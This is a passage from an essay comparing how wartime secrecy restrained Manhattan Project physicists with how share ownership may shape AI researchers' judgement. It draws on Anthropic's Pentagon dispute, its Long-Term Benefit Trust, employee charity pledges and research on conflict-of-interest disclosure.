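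| Changing one's mind | Secrecy hid facts and the deadline left little time, but Germany's defeat was an obvious moment to reconsider | Staff hear both sides of the debate, but shares reward the belief that their own company should continue | The Manhattan Project for judging the facts, because secrecy hid them; probably AI companies for doubting one's employer, because no event forces the question |

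Wartime service therefore made most forms of dissent harder than equity does. Equity mainly harms recent recruits and people's judgement of their own company. The harm to judgement is easy to underestimate because it leaves no evidence. Historians can find a petition that the army suppressed, but not a doubt that a researcher never formed because of her shares.

According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A researcher can agree with that warning and still never seriously ask whether Anthropic should be building advanced AI.

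### People who faced only some of these pressures

Some groups worked under secrecy without equity at stake, or in AI without shares, which helps to separate the two.

DuPont's staff worked for a private company on a secret government project. According to the Nuclear Museum, DuPont looked for chemists and engineers for the plutonium work at its Experimental Station. Some of its senior people owned shares in the company, and Crawford Greenewalt, its liaison with the Chicago laboratory, had married into the du Pont family. But DuPont's fee was one dollar, so its shareholders had very little financial stake in the bomb.

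There is no well-known moral objection before Hiroshima from the staff of DuPont or of Union Carbide, which ran one of the uranium plants at Oak Ridge. Their shares can't explain that, but most of them didn't know what the project was for, which can. Some of their leaders preferred not to know. Groves recalled in his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), that when DuPont's directors met to vote on the contract, papers about the project lay face down in front of them. They were free to read the papers but approved the contract without turning them over.

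DuPont's engineers argued with the Chicago physicists about safety. They insisted on building the first Hanford reactor with room for more fuel than the physicists thought necessary, and the reactor would not have run properly without that extra room. So contractors' staff could object to a design and win, though nobody had asked them whether the plant should be built.

The chemical company Monsanto took over the Clinton Laboratories at Oak Ridge from the University of Chicago on 1 July 1945, so Howard Gest and his colleagues there were also working for an industrial contractor when they signed their petition a few weeks later. Who paid them seems to have mattered less than that they understood what the bomb was and that some had come from Chicago, where people were already arguing about it.

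If equity were the main thing keeping AI researchers calm, those at universities, without shares, should have become worried well before those at companies. Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal who helped to invent the methods behind today's AI, said in 2023 that he had only recently begun to take the danger seriously, and suggested that he might have avoided the question because he wanted to feel good about his work. Geoffrey Hinton, who had worked part-time for Google for a decade and presumably owned its shares, reached a similar view in the same few months and resigned. Two people are a tiny sample, and Bengio had also co-founded an AI start-up, but his explanation would apply equally well to a physicist in 1944, who held no shares in the project.

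Charities that work on AI safety employ many people who are worried about AI, but mostly because worried people apply. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests companies' models, earn civil service salaries and have no shares in those companies. But official secrecy law can bind them, and the institute depends on companies for early access to models. An evaluator might worry that harsh criticism of a company would lose the institute that access.

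Military contracts put company researchers, even those who own shares, in a position much closer to the physicists'. In 2018 Google staff protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse pictures from drones. Nolan writes that their objections contributed to Google's decision not to renew the work, but Amazon and Microsoft then took it over and the project continued.

AI researchers may not know how the military uses their models. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon types into Claude or directly observe how the Pentagon uses it. A researcher there could object to autonomous weapons on principle but never find out whether her model had helped to aim one. On the Manhattan Project, Groves had to use badges and guards to keep people similarly uninformed.

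### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

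On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms for Claude. If it refused, he would either force it to provide Claude on those terms or label it a supply chain risk, a designation intended for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Dario Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Anthropic feared losing several billion dollars of revenue that year.

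Anthropic's leaders, with a great deal of company equity at stake, refused to allow two uses of Claude on partly moral grounds, knowing this might be expensive. That counts against a simple version of the argument that equity discourages dissent. But refusing two uses of a product is much easier than doubting whether it should exist, and Amodei also argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for those uses. A company that turns down a customer can find others, and nine months later Anthropic was worth more than a trillion dollars.

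The dispute is now a test of what happens to a government supplier that objects in public. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. One of the Pentagon's complaints was that an Anthropic executive, speaking to another supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Nobody had tried to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that he had no objection to it. This complaint is a little like Rotblat's file, in which security officers also read too much into very little.

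In September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on a related order under a different law. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority found that the order followed from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had nothing to do with its public advocacy. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the dissenting judge thought this law, too, required malicious intent.

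The fighting in progress at the time also counted against the company. In April the appeals court had refused to suspend the order, weighing "financial harm to a single private company" against the military's needs during an active conflict, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant one.

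The case for the government resembles what Oppenheimer and his fellow advisers told Stimson in 1945. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the President and the public, and that a supplier able to withhold important technology is a risk even if it intends no sabotage. Few people would want a company to decide which wars the country fights. But that is a better reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, which it was always free to do, than to bar its contractors from all business with Anthropic.

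OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the talks collapsing. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its hardware and robotics work, resigned over it. She had worked there about sixteen months, so on a common four-year schedule she would have given up two-thirds of her first grant. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor. They argued that punishing the company would discourage open debate among the people who understood the technology best.

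The open letter "We Will Not Be Divided" had a similar purpose. Its organisers believed that the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece 2026). Compartmentalization had similarly kept critics at Chicago apart. The letter let employees of rival companies find each other in about a day.

### A state-run AI project

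The Department of Energy has called for a "new Manhattan Project" to win the AI race. Common Dreams' opinion piece *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* criticizes the call, partly because wartime secrecy suppressed the scientists' dissent. The call was more a slogan than a plan, and its effect on dissent would depend on how the government handled secrecy and employees' company shares.

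If the government classified the most advanced research but left the companies and their equity in place, a researcher who went public would risk prison as well as her unvested shares. She could still resign and live on the shares she owned, but she would have to keep the secrets she had learned. Staff at different companies could no longer compare what they knew in an open letter. This would be the worst arrangement for dissent, because equity would still influence her judgement and secrecy would rule out most of the ways AI researchers now object.

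If the government instead hired the researchers on ordinary salaries, it would remove the financial reason to feel comfortable, but it would also recreate much of Los Alamos, where people without shares found many other reasons to continue. Government employees have less freedom than the public to criticise the government. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the same can apply to contractors, though it held that the rule did not cover the measures against Anthropic, which went far beyond ending a contract. A researcher who is free to attack her company's safety record today might have to be much more careful if she worked for the government.

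Public ownership doesn't have to involve secrecy. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* reports a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders for a national fund that would receive half the shares of the big AI companies. If the companies issued new shares to the fund until it owned half, an employee's $20 million holding would be worth about $10 million. If the share price then fell by a quarter, she would lose $2.5 million instead of $5 million, which is five years' pay instead of ten on a $500,000 salary. But the government would have a financial reason not to slow AI down, because doing so would reduce the value of its own fund.

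A secret project could still leave some room for dissent if its members could take objections to someone outside it with the power to stop the work. Szilard's petition had to pass through the people running the project it questioned, and it arrived too late. An AI researcher in a classified laboratory would need a way to reach Congress or an independent inspector without going through her managers.

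## Which of the physicists' questions still work for AI researchers

A safe route to Congress helps only researchers who come to doubt their work. Many of the physicists examined their own motives, but mostly after the war. Even Rotblat, who left before the bomb was finished, wrote in 1985 that he could not guarantee he would behave differently in a similar situation, because people seem to abandon their morals once fighting starts. Nobody knows how well the physicists' questions work for someone who is still in the job.

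Most of these questions come from Rotblat's account of why he left and why others stayed, and one comes from wartime secrecy. Each depends on an assumption about the employer that may not be true of an AI company. The physicists seldom needed to ask the last two.

| The physicists' question | The question at an AI company | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Has my reason for joining lapsed? | What event would show that my reason had lapsed, and has it happened? | Needs rewording, because a company's purpose has no end point |
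| Am I here out of curiosity? | Would I still object to this method if it worked? | Still works |
| Am I afraid for my career? | What would I lose by objecting, and what do I gain by keeping quiet? | Too narrow, because a researcher can be unafraid and still have millions at stake |
| Am I leaving the decision to others, and are they entitled to it? | Who decides, who chose them, and what do they own? | Still works, but the answer is less reassuring |
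| Is secrecy keeping me from judging? | What could I find out this week that I have avoided finding out? | A weaker excuse, since much more of the evidence is within reach |
| (seldom needed) | Would I believe this if I owned no shares? | Essential, but hard to answer alone |
| (seldom needed) | Does the remedy I favour happen to cost me nothing? | Useful, and easier to answer |

### Reasons that can lapse

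The first question assumed that the employer had a purpose that events could complete or make pointless. Germany's surrender did this for physicists who had joined to build the bomb before Germany could. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company's legal purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. No news could show that this purpose was complete, so a researcher who joined for it could stay for forty years and still have the same reason to be there.

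She needs a narrower reason that could stop being true. Suppose she joined in 2024 because Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards fell short. When the company dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026, she lost that reason. She might have found a good new reason to stay, as many physicists found one in the war with Japan, but she should have noticed that it was new.

In *Remembering Joseph Rotblat*, a post on a forum for effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time), Lizka offers a template for catching such moments. Before starting a job, she recommends writing down the main reasons for taking it, the red lines that would definitely make you leave, and the red flags that would make you consider leaving very seriously. Her own notes included learning something that badly damaged her trust in the people in charge, and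 seeing important sources of correction close off. She also recommends showing the notes to someone trustworthy.

Rotblat had worked out his reasons for and against a bomb before he joined the Manhattan Project, and Lizka suspects that this is much harder to do from inside. Lise Meitner, who had helped explain fission, and Franco Rasetti, who had worked with Fermi in Rome, both refused to join, as a reader pointed out under Lizka's post.

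There is little direct evidence that written conditions make anyone leave. The closest support comes from the negotiating experiment in which students who listed the weaknesses in their own case became less biased, but they were not giving up a job. A researcher could also revise her list, much as Anthropic revised its policy. A useful condition would describe something she could observe and set a deadline. For example, she might commit to leaving if the company releases a model that failed the company's own safety test and has not fixed it within three months. The condition should also say whether she would wait for her next vesting date.

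### Curiosity and careers

The question about curiosity needs the least rewording, because AI companies attract researchers in much the same way as Los Alamos did. The physicist Victor Weisskopf later called the project "a heroic period of our lives", full of exciting problems and brilliant company. Equipment arrived within days. Rotblat and some colleagues once tested the supply system by ordering a barber's chair, which came with hardly any delay. AI companies have computing power that few universities can match, so their researchers can try things they could not try elsewhere.

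Talking about the dangers of the work can become part of enjoying it. Wilson remembered sitting on the floor while Bohr agonised over the world the bomb would create, and admitted that much of the conversation was playful. He wrote that he did not really understand what they were making until he saw the test explosion, after which almost everyone began to discuss their responsibility. AI researchers have had no single moment like that. The July attack on Hugging Face may be the closest, and it helped change Amodei's mind about slowing down. But another model is always coming, usually more interesting than the last, so a researcher who waits until her curiosity is satisfied to think about the consequences may wait indefinitely. It therefore helps her to ask whether she would still object to a method if it worked, since Oppenheimer dropped his objection to the hydrogen bomb once there was a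 good design.

Lizka also lists features of Los Alamos that made it easier to ignore ethical doubts, including secrecy, admiration for the leaders, urgency in the face of a common enemy, and a young staff. Several would be familiar to people at an AI company. Lizka doesn't think people can avoid every such place, but noticing these features could prompt them to talk to someone outside.

When the physicists asked about careers, they assumed that their employer was temporary. Many professors had university posts to return to, and when the war ended they could leave together without having to explain why. An AI researcher who once had a university post has usually given it up, and her job has no set end when she and her colleagues would all leave. If she wants to keep working on the most advanced models, her obvious alternative is a rival company.

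Fear may not be an AI researcher's main problem, because she can move to a rival fairly easily. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports 2025 research by the investment firm SignalFire, which found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. Someone worried about OpenAI's conduct could therefore leave without giving up her career or changing her work much. If she asked herself only whether she was afraid, she could honestly answer no and overlook what she gained by staying in the industry.

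### Who decides, and what they own

Physicists who let others decide how their work should be used were leaving the decision to an elected government. Rotblat came to reject this deference even for peacetime science. The bomb convinced him that pure research soon finds applications, and he moved into medicine because he wanted to decide for himself how his work should be used. The case for deferring is weaker still at a company, because the public did not choose its leaders, who usually own shares.

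Anthropic's answer is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect and can remove a majority of the company's board. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and the trustees now choose their successors. Anthropic says the trustees hold no equity, take no share of the profits and are paid only for their time. In explaining the trust, it notes that companies often pay directors in shares, which gives them the same financial interests as stockholders, and argues that this works badly when a company's decisions could do great harm to people who have no contract with it.

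This is a version of a remedy from finance, keeping people with a stake away from judgements that the stake could distort. After the collapse of Enron and WorldCom, whose auditors also sold them lucrative consulting services, American rules separated auditing from consulting. By contrast, firms that issued mortgage securities before the financial crisis could hire and fire the agencies that rated those securities. Assessors who own no shares can still have a reason to please the company that pays them, and the same concern applies to outside evaluators paid by an AI company.

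The trust only partly keeps shareholders out of safety decisions. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly and can only change the directors who could. Those directors can own shares. Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, has 9,410, worth about $780,000 at the listing price, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A charitable fund he set up had also expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares, so a rule that covered only personal holdings would miss most of his connection to the share price.

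The founders and employees can also overrule the trust if they act together, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus. Employees vote on some special matters through a separate class of shares, which the company allots almost entirely in proportion to what they have pledged to charity. A researcher who has pledged shares therefore can't say that the decision is entirely up to others. Zvi also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, its independence does not guarantee that anyone on it will notice a dangerous model.

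Excluding every shareholder from safety work would exclude nearly everyone who knows the models well. A more practical arrangement would let shareholders present evidence and argue their case, while people without shares made the decision. The decision-makers would need to understand the technical arguments, but they could still reject them, as Compton, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence rejected the Franck Report despite understanding it.

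The researcher also has less excuse than a physicist for not knowing the facts. Colleagues can show her test results, and outsiders publish criticism every day. Some things remain hidden, such as how the Pentagon uses Claude, but she should start with the evidence she can easily get.

### Whether the shares have changed her view

An AI researcher can't discover by introspection whether she would hold the same beliefs without her shares. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, describe how a doctor might know that one treatment pays him better, sincerely put his patients first, and then find in an unclear case that the better-paid treatment could also be best for them. They think many doctors with ties to opioid makers plausibly believed that the drugs were right for their patients' pain. The chance of an AI catastrophe is very unclear, so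 a researcher's sincerity is little evidence that her shares have not affected her beliefs.

She could compare her view with what she wrote before she joined, or ask a well-informed friend who owns no shares to look at the same evidence. She could also tell her audience what she owns. Disclosure is the most common remedy for conflicts of interest in medicine, partly because it needs little regulation and costs less than the alternatives, according to EASE's *Consequences of conflict of interest disclosure* (2012), a science editors' summary of an article by Loewenstein, Sah and Cain.

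Disclosure can make advice worse. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which people guessed the value of a jar of coins and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers with better information about the jar suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was too high. Advisers who gained from high guesses exaggerated more when they had to disclose that incentive than when they did not. The guessers did not discount the advice enough to make up for this, so disclosure increased the advisers' earnings at the guessers' expense.

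Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, got similar results when people guessed the selling prices of houses in Pittsburgh. They found that many advisers who changed their advice exaggerated more to make up for the distrust they expected, though a smaller group became more restrained. Participants also judged misleading advice to be less unethical if the adviser had disclosed the conflict first. Disclosure seems to make some people feel that the listener is now responsible.

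Disclosing a conflict of interest can also put pressure on the listener. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which people chose between two dice with different prizes. One die was worth more than twice as much on average, and about 92 percent of people preferred it in pilot tests. Some advisers won a prize of their own only if the other person chose the worse die. Of the people these advisers steered towards the worse die, 52 percent took it when the adviser disclosed nothing and 81 percent when the adviser revealed the conflict. People who were told of the conflict trusted the advice less but felt uncomfortable rejecting it, since that would imply that the adviser was corrupt.

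Other researchers have found that disclosure helps when people get repeated feedback on the advice, when they can punish bad advisers, or when advisers have a strong norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. Cain was defending his own earlier work, but his point fits AI well, because nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk the way they can count the coins in a jar. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, suggest that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. That is less reassuring when clients can't tell whose advice was better.

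A researcher who says she owns shares in her employer could mean $50,000 or $100 million, so listeners would not know how much to discount her view. It would help if she gave the amount and said whether she planned to sell. Loewenstein and colleagues found that people weighed a second opinion properly only under nearly perfect conditions. They had to hear both opinions at once, know which adviser had a conflict, and be able to see that the conflicted advice was biased. A journalist could provide some of these conditions by quoting an equally well-informed person with no stake alongside the company's researcher.

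People still deserve to know about a researcher's shares. But disclosing them doesn't correct her own judgement, and it may make her feel she has done enough.

### Remedies that cost nothing

The physicists' proposals rarely affected their own pay. Szilard would have earned the same salary whether the government bombed a city or staged a demonstration in a desert, so he had no financial reason to prefer either.

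An AI researcher's proposals can have very different effects on her wealth. Tighter limits on selling chips to China might make her shares more valuable. A larger safety team at her own company would cost shareholders little and could bring her a promotion. If all the companies slowed down together, the share price would probably fall, though her company would keep its position among them. If her company stopped alone, it could be ruined. She may have good reasons for ranking the proposals in that order, including some from the economics of racing. But if she ranks them exactly from least to most costly for her, she should ask somebody without shares to check her reasoning.

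She can use Anthropic's prospectus to help work out the cost. By Zvi's account, Anthropic says there that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. Coxon was protesting against this use of AI in November. A researcher who supports a ban on it is therefore asking for something that her employer has told investors would badly damage the business. Her position could still be wrong, but it is hard to attribute it to her shares.

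The same question applies to what staff accept from their employers. According to NDTV, Coxon said at Stanford that the companies "only give lip service to slowing down" to stop their employees from leaving. He offered no proof, and the pauses in 2026 did require some sacrifice. But a company gives up little by calling for a slowdown that governments never impose, and the call may still satisfy staff who would otherwise have objected.

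### Selling and pledging shares

Selling the shares removes the incentive more directly than disclosing them, but the lock-up delays sales. It also delays gifts, since many Anthropic employees cannot give away most of their shares until next spring, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Any new grant would give the researcher a new stake. Students in the mock Supreme Court case stayed biased after their role ended, so selling late probably helps less than never having owned much. A company could pay its safety staff in cash, though they might resent earning far less than their colleagues if the shares rose.

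Staff can also give shares away if their employer lets them. The Verge's *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity* reports that OpenAI allowed this about 18 months later than it had promised, and then set a short deadline.

Anthropic goes further by matching its employees' donations with shares of its own. Employees hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and the company gives three shares for each one they donate, according to Mint. Those hired later can pledge up to a quarter, which the company matches one for one. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* reports that the company contributes non-voting shares. About half of the employees take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*.

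The effect on a researcher with $20 million in vested shares depends on when she joined. The table shows what would happen if she pledged the maximum and the share price then fell by a quarter before she or the charity sold anything.

| | Value she keeps | Her own loss | Value promised to charity, with the match | Charity's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | $20 million | $5 million | nothing | nothing |
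| Hired from 17 May 2024 | $15 million | $3.75 million | $10 million | $2.5 million |
| Hired earlier | $10 million | $2.5 million | $40 million | $10 million |

The pledge can halve her personal loss, but she would still lose millions. Each of the seven founders has promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which would leave each with about $4 billion of shares at the listing price. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, a Swedish report on the expected boom in giving, notes that the founders made these promises voluntarily and can withdraw them.

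The pledge also gives an early employee who cares about the charity a new incentive, because the total that depends on the share price rises from $20 million to $50 million. A slowdown might now mean less money for medicine or animal welfare. Worrying about that feels more like conscience than greed, so she may be less likely to question that worry. Some physicists had a similar reason to carry on when they hoped the bomb would save American soldiers. The pledge affects her more strongly the more she values the charity's money compared with her own. If she plans to fund AI safety, she might also reason that a slower pace would achieve some of what the donation was for.

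Most of the pledged money has not been transferred yet. Protos reports that Anthropic matched donations made in August with about 28 million shares. It has reserved more than 550 million shares to meet its promises, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays a TechCrunch report. TechCrunch estimates that employees have pledged about $23 billion and that Anthropic's contribution could reach $53 billion, depending on the share price at the time of transfer.

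Even a completed donation may not end the giver's connection. Some employees will probably give to donor-advised funds, which hold the money while the giver recommends where it should go. Amodei can still vote about 4.6 million Anthropic shares held by such funds, according to Financial Express.

Manifund's *Proposal* describes how an employee can stop her charitable giving from depending on her company's share price. In its example, she donates $25,000 of stock, which the company's match turns into $100,000. A donor with cash swaps $100,000 for those shares, and she can pass the cash to a charity at once. The donor's giving then depends on the share price instead. The example assumes that Anthropic is worth $60 billion. It is now worth more than a trillion, so anyone who made the swap then gave up most of the eventual gain for their charity. An employee who expected such a rise would have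 had a charitable reason not to swap.

The recipients may come to depend on the shares too. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the money will go to effective altruism groups and AI safety research, where some of the people best placed to criticise AI companies work without owning any shares. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes the close ties that already exist between Anthropic and these groups. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and co-founded the organisation that became Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker. Transformer also discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. A safety charity that expects millions in Anthropic shares might hesitate to call for a measure that would halve their value.

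### Whether shares make people more careful

Some people see shares as a safeguard. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic's commercial success follows from building safe AI, because businesses want models they can easily control and understand. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the prospectus likewise describes a culture in which capability and safety reinforce each other. On this view, a researcher whose shares vest over four years has more reason to prevent a disaster than someone on a salary, and little to gain from a risky release that lifts the price for a week.

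Amodei also argues that Anthropic's staff stay because they believe in its mission. He said Meta, with its enormous pay offers, was trying to buy "something that cannot be bought". SignalFire found that 80 percent of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, against 78 percent at Google DeepMind and 67 percent at OpenAI. But after two years on a common vesting schedule, half of an employee's first grant is still unvested, so these figures can't show whether people stayed for the mission or for their remaining shares.

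The safeguard argument is convincing for ordinary failures. If a model deletes customers' files or leaks their data, customers leave and the shares fall, so staff who own shares have good reason to prevent it. The argument gets weaker as the harm falls on people who are not customers. Suppose a risky release would raise the share price by a tenth if it went well and destroy the company if it went badly. A shareholder who thought only about money would support it as long as:

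chance of disaster < gain ÷ (1 + gain)

If shares would rise 10 percent without a disaster and become worthless with one, their owner breaks even, on average, when the chance of disaster is about 9 percent. At a 5 percent chance, someone with $20 million in shares could still expect to come out $900,000 ahead, and the calculation would be the same if the disaster killed a million people. Zvi similarly remarks that Anthropic's stock and bonds would perform identically if the company killed everyone.

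Anthropic does not rely on shares to handle extreme events either. It says that public benefit and commercial success rarely conflict in everyday decisions, but that the potential for extreme events requires a different structure, its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees who are supposed to help with those events own no shares.
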